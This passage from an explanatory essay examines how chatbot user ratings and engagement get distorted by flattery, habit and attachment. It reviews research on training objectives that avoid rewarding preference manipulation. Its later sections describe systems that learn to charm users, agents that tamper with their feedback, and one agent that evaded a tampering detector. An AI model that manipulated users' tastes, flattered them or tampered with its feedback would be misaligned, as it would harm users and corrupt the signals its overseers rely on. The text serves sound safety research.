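Each z measures how far A's answer exceeds B's on one feature: length, headings, bold text or lists. Each γ is the weight that voters appear to give that feature, and the regression estimates these weights together with the models' strengths. To measure length, Li and colleagues divide the difference between the two answers' token counts (a token is a word or part of a word) by their combined count. A 20-token difference therefore scores 0.02 when A's answer has 520 tokens and B's has 500, but 0.33 when A's has 40 and B's has 20.

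Suppose two chatbots are equally strong, but one writes longer answers, which adds 0.24 to the sum inside the brackets. That chatbot will win about 56% of the votes. The original formula would count this lead as greater strength, while the corrected one assigns it to length and rates the two chatbots equal. When Li and colleagues applied the correction, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose substantially. Length mattered far more than the other three features.

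In April 2025, Meta's entry on LMArena showed how much a developer could gain from voters' tastes. The company entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick that differed from the one it released to the public. LMArena said Meta should have made clear that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, and The Decoder (2025) reports that Meta's entry consistently gave longer and more heavily formatted answers. The public version came 32nd when LMArena added it, according to a user's post in TechEDT's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

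LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later extended the correction to emoji and tone. A language model sorted the chatbots' replies into five tones, from very negative to very positive. Very positive replies beat neutral ones 64% of the time. In the correction, length has a weight of 0.24 and headings have a weight of 0.03. After the correction, Meta's customised entry dropped in the ranking and the plainer Claude 3.7 rose.

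This method corrects only for the features that somebody has thought to count. None of the listed features measures whether an answer agrees with the user, so a model could still get credit for flattery. The correction can also remove real value. If longer answers win because they explain more, the regression may attribute their success to length alone. Li and colleagues acknowledge this problem and propose randomised trials. One such trial could present the same content in two styles, so that any difference in votes would come from the style.

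Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes another ranking, which corrects for length, formatting and loading time. GPT-5 Chat ranked first on 20 September 2025, about six weeks after the launch that provoked the #keep4o protests.

### Raters who never used the model

A developer can also find people who have never used a model and ask them to compare its answers with another model's. They have no habits or shared history with it, and the model can't have changed their tastes.

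Suppose 65% of a model's regular users prefer its answers to its successor's, but only 50% of newcomers do. Attachment may explain part of the gap, but self-selection also contributes, because people who disliked the model stopped using it. Regular users may also know more about the model. A programmer who has worked with it for months may have noticed that its code is easier to maintain, which a newcomer can't tell from a single answer. Randomly assigning people to use the model or not would remove the self-selection but not the difference in knowledge.

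Testing a model on newcomers does not remove the preferences they share with everyone else. After a single conversation, Cheng and colleagues' participants preferred an AI that endorsed their behaviour, so a panel of newcomers would probably favour a flatterer too. Newcomers to one model may also have spent years using others with a similar manner.

### Ratings after the outcome

The bicycle repair shop owner liked the answer that called his budget sound. He would probably rate it differently in January, after running out of money. Asking users to rate an answer again once they know the outcome removes approval based on a mistake, provided that events have exposed the mistake.

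Events don't always correct a user's judgment. Users in Sharma and colleagues' data who had come to believe something false might believe it just as firmly six months later. People also tend to defend decisions they have already made.

Luck also complicates these ratings. A shop can fail despite good advice or succeed despite bad advice. If a company randomly assigns users to two versions of a model and follows enough of them, luck should roughly balance between the groups. The company should also ask about facts where it can, such as whether an insurer paid a claim, and try to reach people who have stopped using the product. Those people are the least likely to answer a survey inside the app, and some of them may have left because the advice was bad.

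### Measures kept out of training

Developers can limit the effects of Goodhart's law by keeping some measures of task success and wellbeing out of training. In the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, for instance, the researchers adjusted the model's friendliness and separately measured participants' emotional and social health. Meta's experiment with heart reactions provides a weaker check because the training rewarded both predicted helpfulness and predicted hearts. A measure kept out of training might have shown a larger loss.

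A measure can mislead even if nobody trained on it. Attachment may lead users to answer a wellbeing questionnaire more cheerfully, so it helps to include results that depend less on feelings, such as hours slept or whether a program runs. Using a measure to choose between models can also make it less reliable, as in the example of the hundred candidates. To address this, a company can choose the model with one set of measures, then check it against another set that nobody has looked at until the choice is final.

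### Paying people to take a break

People who use something every day may want it partly from habit. Researchers can test this by paying some of them to stop for a few weeks and then letting them choose whether to resume.

In 2020 Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and two other economists published an experiment in which they paid people to deactivate their Facebook accounts for four weeks. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) reports that this cut participants' Facebook use by an hour a day and raised an index of their wellbeing by 0.09 standard deviations. The gain was small, but anyone who judged Facebook's value by the hours people spent on it would have expected a loss.

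*Digital Addiction* describes a second experiment, with about 2,000 American adults who installed an app that recorded their phone use. The economists studied six products: Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. They offered a randomly chosen group $2.50 for each hour the participants cut from their use over three weeks. The group's average use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. In the three weeks after the payments ended, the group still used the products 19 minutes a day less than the control group, and in the three weeks after that, 12 minutes less. Some of their earlier use had therefore depended on habit.

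A separate random group could set daily time limits that were hard to override. Nobody paid them to do so, but 78% set limits that restricted their use, and their use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. They had been using their phones more than they themselves thought best, which Allcott and colleagues call a self-control problem.

An economic model combines the two results. Giving in to temptation today strengthens the habit, which increases use tomorrow, so removing temptation for good should reduce use by more than the limits did in 12 weeks. The model predicts a long-run reduction of 48 minutes out of 153, or 31%. It also predicts that the effect of the limits would grow during the experiment, but the effect shrank slightly. The participants were volunteers, and the experiment took place at the start of the coronavirus pandemic. The estimate rose when the economists reweighted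 the sample to resemble American adults more closely.

A chatbot company could adapt the paid break by asking people to switch models instead of giving up AI. It might pay some of a model's regular users to use its successor for four weeks, then let them choose between the two. By then they would have got over the initial loss and learned what the successor can do. If they still preferred the old model, their choice would be better evidence of its value than a petition signed on the day the company announced its retirement.

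The break may not remove all the effects of attachment. Robinson and Berridge found that sensitised wanting can last for years, so a craving may survive a month's absence. The most attached users may also refuse the payment. A person who chooses the successor after four weeks may have formed a new habit, so the company should also pay the successor's users to try the old model.

### When users would pay for everyone to quit

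When one person is paid to take a break from a product, everyone else keeps using it. On social media, someone who quits alone may miss out on what their friends are doing. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, measured this effect by asking more than 1,000 American college students how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their accounts for four weeks in different circumstances. The students' answers could have real financial consequences.

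| What students would give up for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Their own account, while others kept theirs | Needed $55 | Needed $47 |
| Their own account, after the researchers had asked the other participants to quit for pay | Needed $39 | Needed $37 |
| Every participant's account, including their own | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

The figures are averages among active users. Although the first row would ordinarily count as proof that users value the products highly, 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would pay to have everyone at their university who took part, themselves included, stop using the product. Asked why they still used it, they most often cited fear of missing out.

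The researchers said they would carry out the group deactivation only if they could recruit two-thirds of the students at a university, and Instagram users put the chance of this at about 45% on average. Those who thought it more likely valued the product even less, so doubt about the plan doesn't explain the result. A general dislike of technology companies doesn't explain it either, because the same method gave a large positive value for navigation apps. Self-selection is a bigger worry, because only 57% of people who began the TikTok survey and 46% of those who began the Instagram survey agreed to join the deactivation study.

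Conversations with a chatbot are mostly private, so its users probably have less reason to fear missing out. But a student might use one mainly because classmates do, and wish that no one in the class had it. Retention data would count this student as a satisfied user, and so would a blind test if the answers were good. Bursztyn and colleagues' method could show how many such students there are.

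### A worked example

Economists often measure a product's benefit by consumer surplus, the difference between the maximum people would pay for it and what they do pay. Consumer surplus overstates the benefit if self-control problems cause some of the use.

Suppose someone uses a free product for 100 minutes a day, and 31 of those minutes come from self-control problems. Suppose also that demand is linear, with each extra unit of price per minute reducing use by one minute. The calculation has four steps.

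1. At a price of p, the person uses the product for 100 − p minutes. After q minutes, the next minute therefore appears to be worth 100 − q units. The total for the day is the area of a triangle, ½ × 100 × 100 = 5,000 units. This is the naive estimate.
2. Without self-control problems, the person would stop after 69 minutes. If temptation inflates the apparent value of every minute equally (a parallel shift), the next minute is really worth 69 − q.
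3. The first 69 minutes are then worth ½ × 69 × 69 = 2,380.5 units. Each later minute is worth less than nothing, because the person would rather have spent it on something else. Together, the last 31 minutes cost ½ × 31 × 31 = 480.5 units.
4. The true surplus is 2,380.5 − 480.5 = 1,900 units, or 38% of the naive estimate.

Temptation makes each minute look 31 units more valuable than it is, which adds up to 3,100 units over 100 minutes. Subtracting this from the original 5,000 is a quicker way to get the same answer, 1,900. In general, if self-control problems cause a share s of the use, the true surplus is (1 − 2s) times the naive estimate, so it reaches zero when they cause half the use.

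The person is still better off with the product than without it. Cutting the excess 31 minutes would raise the surplus only from 1,900 to 2,380.5 units. The error in the naive estimate is therefore much larger than the loss from overuse.

The 38% depends heavily on the assumptions.

| Change to the example | True surplus as a share of the naive estimate |
|---|---|
| None | 38% |
| Self-control problems cause 16 minutes instead of 31 | 68% |
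| Temptation doesn't affect the first minute and grows steadily with use | 55% |
| Each rise in price cuts use by a constant percentage, so a few minutes are worth a great deal | 63% |
| Self-control problems cause 50 minutes | 0% |

The 16-minute row uses the reduction that the time limits produced directly, while the original 31 minutes also include use due to the habit that overuse builds. The right figure depends partly on whether habit makes the extra minutes more enjoyable or only harder to resist. Allcott and colleagues could not measure how past use directly affects people's welfare, so they did not attempt a full calculation. Using a simpler model that excluded habit, they estimated that overuse costs about 22 cents per person per day, or $19.2 billion a year across 240 million American users.

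An average can also hide people who are worse off. Suppose half the users have no self-control problem, while such a problem accounts for 62 of the other half's 100 minutes. Self-control problems still account for 31 minutes on average, and the average surplus is still 1,900 units. But each user in the first group gains 5,000 units, while each user in the second loses 1,200. Actual differences between people seem to be large. In *Digital Addiction*, the estimated effect of temptation was under 10 minutes a day for 26% of participants and over 100 minutes for 13%.

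The example doesn't transfer directly to chatbots. Nobody knows what share of chatbot use comes from self-control problems, though the share is probably much smaller for repairing spreadsheets than for late-night companionship. Flattery also differs from temptation in that a flattered user may not want to use the chatbot less, so an experiment with time limits would not detect the problem.

### How governments have discounted demand

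Governments have had to put figures on this kind of discount. If a regulation leads people to smoke less, their health improves but they lose whatever pleasure smoking gave them. *Tobacco Regulation and Cost-Benefit Analysis* (Levy, Norton and Smith, 2016) recounts how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has repeatedly revised its estimate of how much of the health gain this lost pleasure cancels out.

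| Year | Regulation | Share of smokers' health gains that lost pleasure cancels out |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | Limits on sales to minors, proposed | None, because adults could go on smoking |
| 2010 | Graphic warning labels, proposed | 50% |
| 2011 | Graphic warning labels, final | Between 10% and 93% |
| 2014 | Extension to e-cigarettes and cigars, proposed | Between 67% and 84% |
| 2016 | Extension to e-cigarettes and cigars, final | No estimate |

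In 2016 the agency instead calculated how large the benefits would have to be to justify the costs.

Both sides attacked the 50% figure. A coalition of health groups called the idea "wholly improper and inappropriate", while an economist working for tobacco companies called the method arbitrary. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids publicised a paper by economists who argued that nearly all the lost pleasure should be ignored, because many smokers regret having started and smoke mainly to avoid withdrawal. W. Kip Viscusi, an economist whom tobacco companies had paid for his comments, argued that smokers know the risks and may even overestimate them.

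Levy and colleagues think that both sides were arguing about the wrong quantity. They would work out how much people would smoke if they were fully informed and unbiased, and use those preferences to value any change in smoking. The worked example treats the 69-minute user the same way. This method needs no separate deduction for lost pleasure, because an informed smoker's preferences already reflect the trade-off between pleasure and health. But those preferences are hard to identify. Levy and colleagues note that, despite the long history of research on smoking, no empirical test clearly separates rational smokers from partly irrational ones.

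Australia's government faced the same problem with gambling and dealt with it by comparing problem gamblers with other gamblers. According to the Productivity Commission's *Australia's Gambling Industries* (1999), problem gamblers were 2.1% of adults but accounted for about a third of the money lost. They lost about A$12,000 a year each, compared with just under A$650 for other gamblers. The Commission assumed that a problem gambler would, without the problem, spend as much as a regular recreational gambler and get similar satisfaction from it. It did not accept problem gamblers' actual spending as a measure of their enjoyment.

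The gambling industry had argued that addicts choose their addictions rationally. The Commission replied that this failed "a basic reality check", since problem gamblers tried to stop and even had themselves banned from venues. It estimated that gambling brought consumers and the government A$4.4 billion to A$6.1 billion in benefits a year, and that problem gambling cost A$1.8 billion to A$5.6 billion. The net result could range from a loss of A$1.2 billion to a gain of A$4.3 billion.

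How an analysis treats the heaviest users can decide its result. In a submission to the inquiry, Blandy and Hawke (1999) calculated that if all gamblers were rational, so that their demand could be taken at face value, problem gamblers would appear to gain A$5.1 billion, nearly half of the industry's total benefit. When they compared problem gamblers with ordinary regular gamblers, this gain became a loss of A$0.9 billion.

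Using non-addicted consumers as the benchmark is also open to question. Massin and Miéra (2020) reanalysed the Commission's data and concluded that existing ways of doing so can produce large errors. A chatbot company that valued its heaviest users' conversations as though they talked no more than average might also undervalue some of them. Some people talk to a chatbot for hours because they are housebound or have nobody else, and they may gain more from it than an average user does. Before applying the Australian method, the company would need evidence that a person's heavy use was a problem for them, such as failed attempts to cut down.

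### What developers say they do

OpenAI launched an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 based on good A/B test results, then withdrew it and changed its launch rules. It said problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, could be grounds for stopping a launch. It also promised to block launches on the basis of "proxy measurements or qualitative signals", even if A/B tests looked good. This allows people who notice flattery to overrule evidence of user demand. But the promise didn't specify how serious a concern must be or who decides, so outsiders can't easily tell whether OpenAI is keeping it.

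In August 2025, OpenAI said it cared less about time spent than about whether people had done what they came for, and it introduced break reminders for long sessions. It still relied on return visits, which are a better measure than hours because someone who gets a quick answer and leaves can still count as a success. But someone who comes back out of habit also counts as a success, and none of the corrections described above applies to return visits.

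Reports from inside the company suggest that these measures have had more influence than the policy implies. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's memory could turn personal details into ads* cites reporting by The Information that OpenAI was prioritizing engagement metrics when it tuned its finished models, with the aim of getting people to log in every day. One example it gives is that the chatbot often ends an answer with several suggestions for what to ask next. Such suggestions can be useful, so the company would need to know whether people who follow them get more done.

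OpenAI has also used attachment to guide design. When it announced GPT-4o's final retirement in January 2026, it said that feedback from people who liked the model had directly shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that users could now adjust how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT was. These changes gave people something they had asked for, but they also meant that OpenAI designed later models around tastes GPT-4o may have formed, without first finding out whether warmth had done those users any good.

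An evaluation of emotional reliance could help separate a model's value from users' attachment to it. In May 2025 OpenAI said it was researching emotional reliance but had not yet made it part of its pre-launch checks. A company can test a model before launch by giving it scripted conversations with, say, a user who has stopped seeing friends, and scoring whether its replies encourage or discourage dependence. This is quick and would catch a chatbot that pleads with people to stay. But Kirk and colleagues found that attachment grew over weeks of ordinary friendly conversation, and a scorer might find no fault with any single reply in such conversations. To detect this, the company has to follow users over time and compare groups it has assigned to different versions of the model.

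### Preventing convenient discounts

Discounting demand could give companies an excuse to ignore anyone who complains. A company could report return visits in full to investors, then dismiss the same users' objections to losing a model as mere attachment. The Reason Foundation's *Consumer Surplus in the FDA’s Tobacco Regulations* goes further, arguing that an adult's benefits are subjective and nobody else can appraise them, so regulators should count, without adjustment, the consumer surplus that smokers' choices reveal.

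That goes too far, since smokers who try to quit and gamblers who ban themselves from casinos are judging their own benefits, and their judgment differs from what their purchases suggest. But the worry about abuse is justified. With the FDA's discount range of 10% to 93%, the net benefit of a health gain worth $100 could have been anywhere from $90 to $7, and an official who wanted a particular answer could have found a respectable assumption to support it.

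The most important safeguard is for the company to set the discount before it knows whom the discount will help. Suppose a paid-break experiment shows that users lose 40% of their preference for their current model after a month with an alternative. The company could then announce that, for the next year, it will count such preferences at 60% of their measured size. If users of the current model prefer it to a proposed replacement by ten percentage points, the company counts this as six. It must apply the same discount when users prefer a model it wants to keep. It may revise the figure after a new experiment, but only for later decisions. A company that has no estimate when a protest begins should not produce one in response.

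Separate discounts for different uses would be fairer than a single figure, because a programmer's preference is easier to check than a companion user's. The company should also set the categories of use in advance, since otherwise it could move troublesome users into the category that counts least.

Some further rules would make the discount harder to misuse:

- Outside researchers, with access to the data, should estimate it or at least check it.
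- Users who object to a change should choose some of the prompts for the blind comparison, so that it tests what they are complaining about.
- The discount should apply only to demand as evidence of value, and not to the other claims in a petition.
- The company should publish the undiscounted figures alongside the discounted ones, so that anyone who disagrees with the discount can apply their own.

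## Training objectives that do not reward creating demand

A discount corrects a demand signal after training has distorted it. A developer could also try to change the training so that a model gets no reward for making people want it more. Researchers have proposed several ways to do this, first for recommender systems and simulated agents and more recently for chatbots.

### A decision problem in which tastes can change

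Reinforcement learning usually treats a task as a Markov decision process, in which a system in some state takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. The rule that assigns rewards stays the same throughout. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that methods for aligning AI with human values likewise still assume fixed preferences. They aim either at one set of values or at whatever a particular user currently seems to want.

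Carroll and colleagues drop the assumption. Their dynamic-reward Markov decision process adds the user's frame of mind, θ, which covers beliefs and emotions as well as preferences. The system's actions can change it:

- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the chance that action a leads from state s and frame of mind θ to state s′ and frame of mind θ′.
- R_θ(s, a, s′) is the score that a person in frame of mind θ gives to that action and its result.

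One person can therefore score the same action differently at different times, and the definition leaves open which score should count.

Suppose a student uses a chatbot for two sessions of chemistry homework. In each session, the chatbot can either help with the homework or spend the time charming her. If it charms her, she becomes so fond of it that she rates anything it does in the next session 20 points higher. After a session of homework help, her preferences return to what they were originally. The student is invented, but the scores come from an example by Carroll and colleagues.

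| What the chatbot does | Score from her original taste | Score from her charmed taste |
|---|---|---|
| Helps | 5 | 25 |
| Charms | 0 | 20 |

If the chatbot helps the user in both of two sessions, it scores 5 + 5 = 10 points. If it charms her in the first and helps her in the second, it scores 0 + 25 = 25. Over ten sessions, the highest-scoring plan is to charm her nine times and then help once, which scores 185 points, compared with 50 for helping every time. A system that maximises the ratings she gives at the time will learn to charm her.

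She would reject this plan by either taste. By her original taste, two sessions of help score 10 points and charm followed by help scores 5. By her charmed taste, they score 50 and 45. Charm wins only because the total adds scores from both tastes, and everything scores higher by her charmed taste.

Even if the generous scores reflect real happiness, which ought to count, weighing them against the earlier scores assumes that a point means the same thing before and after the change. Carroll and colleagues see no safe way to establish this. The student also could not protect herself by voting strategically. If her original self gave charm −1,000 to prevent it, her charmed self could respond with +2,000, and neither would have a reason to stop escalating.

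### Whose preferences should count

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives a developer might choose for such a problem. They find that each either permits influence people wouldn't want or forbids changes that might do them good.

| Objective | Whose preferences judge the system | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Those the user has at each moment | Rewards making the user easier to please |
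| Final | Those the user has at the end | Rewards winning the user over by any means |
| Initial | Those the user had at the start | Can hold back later changes of mind |
| Natural shifts | Those the user would have had without the AI | Gives up on helping the user to improve on them |
| Constrained real-time | Current ones, if they develop exactly as they would have without the AI | Rules out teaching, and often everything else |
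| Myopic | Current ones, looking one step ahead | Permits any influence that pays at once |
| Privileged | One set that the developer picks as correct | Someone has to know which set is correct |
| Unambiguous improvement | Every set the user might come to have | Often permits only inaction |

Using final preferences has the advantage that people often understand an experience better afterwards, but it would give the chatbot an incentive to help the student in the first session and charm her in the second. She would then judge both sessions by her charmed taste and award 25 + 20 = 45 points. Carroll and colleagues think the usual training of chatbots resembles this objective, since people judge an answer after reading it. Anything in the answer that wins the reader over, including flattery or an air of authority, counts in its favour.

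Training on users' initial preferences would protect the student, but it can trap other people. Suppose Bob, whom an AI system could turn into a conspiracy theorist, is already one when the developer records his preferences. The best policy under this objective is to keep him one, and to draw him back if he begins to have doubts. Recording his preferences again every year wouldn't necessarily help, because he might ask for more of the same.

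Serving a person's initial preferences can also harm that person. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man named Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that serves his initial preferences will push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he would rate every step as a poet at −10. An assistant that serves the preferences he would have had without the AI will do the same, because he would have kept longing to be a poet.

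Carroll and colleagues describe a second character, Diana, who has the same scores as Bob. She is tired and scrolling on her phone when an AI personal trainer considers nudging her to exercise. She doesn't want the nudge, but she will be glad of it once she is energised. Many people would want the system to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone, but a formula based only on the scores must treat them the same way. The developer also has to decide which changes of preference are legitimate, for example by asking whether the influence could work if the system were open about it.

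The last objective in the table, which Carroll and colleagues call ParetoUD, does not require such a view. It allows the system to act only if the result is at least as good as inaction under every set of preferences the user might come to have. Taylor, for example, can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The AI may encourage either career, because Taylor's present self and both future selves agree that staying stuck is the worst outcome. In Bob's and Diana's cases, the objective does not allow the AI to act.

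*Constructive Alignment* (2026) predicts that ParetoUD would often recommend inaction in real situations too. For almost anything a chatbot does, almost any of its millions of users might have a possible future self who would object. *Constructive Alignment* adds that the field still lacks an account of how people's judgements should develop while they interact with a system that adapts to them.

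### Looking fewer steps ahead

A simpler remedy is to shorten the system's horizon, the number of steps over which it adds up rewards. With a horizon of one session, the chatbot gets 5 points for helping the student and 0 for charming her, so it helps. A horizon of one or two rounds also protects Bob.

Carroll and colleagues study simple cases with two possible tastes and a change between them that can't be undone. They prove that a system with a long enough horizon will bring about the change if it leads to a higher average rating in the long run than any plan that leaves the taste alone. A short horizon can also leave a system unable to carry out a slow plan, but this equally prevents good plans that take time, such as teaching someone to do their own budget.

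Shortening the horizon can introduce other problems. Clickbait is rewarded at once, because people click before they discover that the article is poor, and they lose trust later. A system with a longer horizon can learn to avoid clickbait, which was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. But a longer horizon might also let a system learn to build habits in its users.

Exploiting a taste that users already have takes only one step, because a user who likes praise will rate an answer higher for containing it. If the student enjoyed flattery enough to give it 6 points from the start, a chatbot with a horizon of one session would flatter her instead of helping. Meta's training on heart reactions scored each answer separately, and its chatbot still learned to say cheerful goodbyes. Most sycophancy exploits existing tastes, so a developer who shortens the horizon to a single answer should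 expect it to remain.

A system may also optimize over a longer horizon than it appears to. In 2016, YouTube's recommender chose videos one at a time, based on how long it predicted the whole session would last. Each new version learned from what users did under the previous one. Carroll and colleagues show that repeating this process amounts to a standard method for long-horizon planning and should converge on the same result if the predictions are accurate enough. A chatbot company that scores single answers by whether the user returns within a month would be in a similar position.

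### Penalising changes of taste

Another approach still optimizes over a long horizon but penalizes the system for shifting people's tastes. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes that a company predict these shifts before it releases a recommender. The company would train a model on users' past choices, then simulate how their preferences would develop under the new system. It would compare the result with a baseline it considers safe, such as users' initial preferences or how their tastes would drift if they saw random items.

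The penalty is how much users engage with the items they choose, minus how much they would have engaged with the same items under the baseline preferences. In the student's case, charm followed by help scores 0 + 25 under her tastes at the time and 0 + 5 under her original taste, so the penalty is 20. If the developer subtracts w times the penalty, this plan scores 25 − 20w, while helping twice still scores 10. Helping twice therefore scores higher once w exceeds 0.75.

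At w = 1, the ratings based on her altered taste cancel out, leaving only those based on her original taste. A full penalty therefore has the same drawbacks as judging by initial preferences, or by naturally shifted preferences if the developer uses those as the baseline. It would also count against a good teacher whose pupils came to enjoy chemistry. The 2022 paper acknowledges that its penalty will apply to some harmless systems.

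In the paper's simulations, the penalised recommender scored best on a metric that counted unwanted shifts. A short-horizon recommender scored 40% worse, and a long-horizon one scored 35% worse than the short-horizon one. But the users were simulated, and a recommender trained with a penalty for unwanted shifts should do well on a metric that counts them.

Chatbots also lack an obvious baseline, because random answers are useless, whereas people can still watch randomly recommended videos. A company could compare users with a control group that has a plainer version, but the trial by Kirk and colleagues showed that plain versions also change users' tastes.

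### Giving no credit for a changed taste

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, proposed that the training objective ignore any benefit gained by changing a user's tastes, rather than penalise the change. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what we want for it and easy to do harm by deliberately manipulating it, as with political beliefs. The system is rewarded for the effects of its actions, except those it produces by changing the delicate part.

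In their illustration, a robot wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns 1 point and a short path earns 10, but someone is standing on the short path beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and takes the short path. If the person's position is treated as delicate, the agent calculates its reward as though the person were still standing there, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long path. This agent has no incentive to push the person in, but it isn't trying to keep them dry either, and it will use the short path if they fall in by accident.

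A chatbot with this objective would score charming the student and then helping her at 0 + 5, because it would get no credit for her new generosity. It could still respond if she came to love chemistry for some other reason.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the idea on simulated recommenders, with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users became more interested in whatever topics they saw. The recommenders learned from clicks, and every ten steps the simulation replaced the worst performers with copies of the best, much as a company chooses between versions by A/B test. When the researchers calculated the scores used for this selection as though users' preferences had not responded to the recommendations, the preferences drifted more slowly and the recommenders lost little accuracy.

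But they still drifted, and did so even when the recommendations were random. Removing the reward for an effect doesn't stop it happening by accident. The method is safe only if accidental influence is mostly harmless, which Farquhar and colleagues admit is difficult to prove.

The developer must also decide what counts as delicate. The simulation protected users' interests but let the recommender influence their loyalty, which is reasonable because a recommender may earn loyalty through good service. For a chatbot, though, loyalty is what is in dispute. If a company protected users' opinions but not their attachment, training could still reward the model for making them attached.

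Measurement is also a problem. Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments alone can't isolate the effects a model has by changing users' tastes over several steps. A developer would therefore need a simulation of users and some strong assumptions, not just A/B tests.

### Asking about an action the system did not take

A person's rating of an action is less trustworthy when the action has influenced them. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato et al., 2020) describes a personal assistant that could make its user dependent on addictive games. The user's preferences would then be easier to predict and satisfy, so ratings would rise. The DeepMind researchers call this problem tampering and built a simulated world, also named REALab, to study it. The simulation stores an agent's feedback in the positions of blocks, which the agent can push to raise its score.

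Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, proposed a remedy in which the agent independently draws two actions from the same policy at each step. It carries out one, asks the supervisor about the other, and learns only from the supervisor's answer.

Suppose the student gives her rating at the end of each session, after any charm has taken effect. Ordinary training then records 20 for charm and 5 for help. With decoupled approval, the chatbot charms her in some share p of sessions, but it chooses which action to ask her about at random, independently of what it did. Her average rating is 5 + 20p for help and 0 + 20p for charm. Help stays 5 points ahead whatever p is, because being charmed raises her ratings of both actions equally.

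The researchers tested this on a task in which an agent collects apples in a 3D room, and the results cover one family of learning algorithms.

| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval of each action, without decoupling | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Standard learning with feedback the agent couldn't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

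Most of the improvement came from approving one action at a time, which is a short-horizon objective. Decoupling reduced the remaining tampering to the level of an agent with secure feedback. The researchers also trained a detector to catch and penalise tampering, but the agent evaded it and tampered in 84% of episodes.

The guarantee for decoupled approval depends on influence raising all ratings by the same amount. Uesato and colleagues say this is too strong for many real settings, because some actions are "self-aggrandizing", meaning that they raise their own ratings more than those of other actions. Flattery is such an action when it gives users a taste for flattery. Suppose the charmed student scores charm at 30 instead of 20, while help stays at 25. If the chatbot charms her in a fraction p of their sessions, her average score is 5 + 20p for help and 30p for charm, so charm scores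 higher once p exceeds one half. Uesato and colleagues suspect that their method could still work if such actions are rare enough during training.

Decoupling also requires people to judge an action and its later consequences without having experienced either. If they already like flattery, they may approve of it in a hypothetical answer as readily as in a real one.

### Ratings after a simulated outcome

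The experiments on recommenders and apple-collecting agents date from 2020 to 2022 and did not involve chatbots. Liang, Hu and colleagues tested a remedy on language models in *RLHS* (2025). They argue that people who rate an answer immediately are partly rating their own prediction of what will happen afterward, and that a chatbot can make this prediction more favorable without improving the result. Their method shows raters a simulated outcome before they rate the answer.

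One test case was a shopping assistant. Only the chatbot could see the price and features of three products. In training, a larger language model played the customer and chose whether to buy. It was then told, for example, whether the television had the 8K resolution the customer needed, and only after that did it compare the chatbot's service with an alternative. The simulated outcomes may contain errors, but those errors don't depend on what the chatbot told the customer, so the chatbot can't gain by exaggerating.

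The researchers trained two versions of a small open model, Llama 3 8B, and had 200 people shop with one or the other. A purchase that didn't meet the customer's requirement scored −1, no purchase scored 0, and a suitable purchase scored up to 1, depending on how its price compared with the cheapest suitable option.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
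|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the choice, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True benefit to the customer | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret, from buyers who returned the item | 64% | 23% |

A company that looked only at the first row would have seen no meaningful difference between the two versions. Yet customers of the first version did worse on average than if they had bought nothing. Immediate ratings correlated with true benefit for the version trained on outcomes, but the researchers found no significant correlation for the first version. So the training method can affect both how good a model is and how well its users' approval indicates that.

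This remedy suits questions such as the one about the bicycle repair shop's budget, where a simulation could run forward to January before anyone rated the advice. It suits personal advice less well, because nobody can simulate the next five years of a marriage with much confidence. Liang and colleagues say that longer and more complex situations will need a more adaptive method.

The method also assumes that the customer's preferences stay the same. It corrects false expectations, but if a chatbot has changed what a person wants, the person may approve of the result in hindsight. The student would still give high ratings after learning exactly what happened in both sessions. The training had only a small effect on a separate test of sycophancy, where lower is better. The original model scored 0.685, the version trained on immediate ratings 0.700 and the version trained on outcomes 0.667.

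### What dropping user feedback would lose

A developer could stop training on users' reactions. That would break the loop in which a model changes its users and then learns from their changed ratings. Training would still reward answers that appeal to tastes users share with other people. Paid annotators also like agreement, for example, and an automatic judge trained on their choices will give it higher scores.

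Ignoring user feedback would also lose information about failures. Suppose a fault affects one conversation in 20,000. A test of 2,000 typical prompts has about a 90% chance of missing it. In ten million real conversations, the fault will appear about 500 times, and if one affected user in ten complains, the developer will have 50 reports. Users also know about failures that no tester does, such as when the chatbot misreads their accounts or writes code that breaks an old program at their office.

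The developer can use these reports without turning them into a reward. An engineer can investigate each complaint and, if the model made a mistake, train it on a corrected answer. This is slower and more expensive than feeding millions of clicks into a reward model, and it works best for faults that someone can verify.

Training a model only to receive fewer complaints would recreate the original problem, because the model could avoid complaints by hiding its faults. Flattered or misled users have little reason to complain, so a developer would also have to check a random sample of conversations that nobody complained about.
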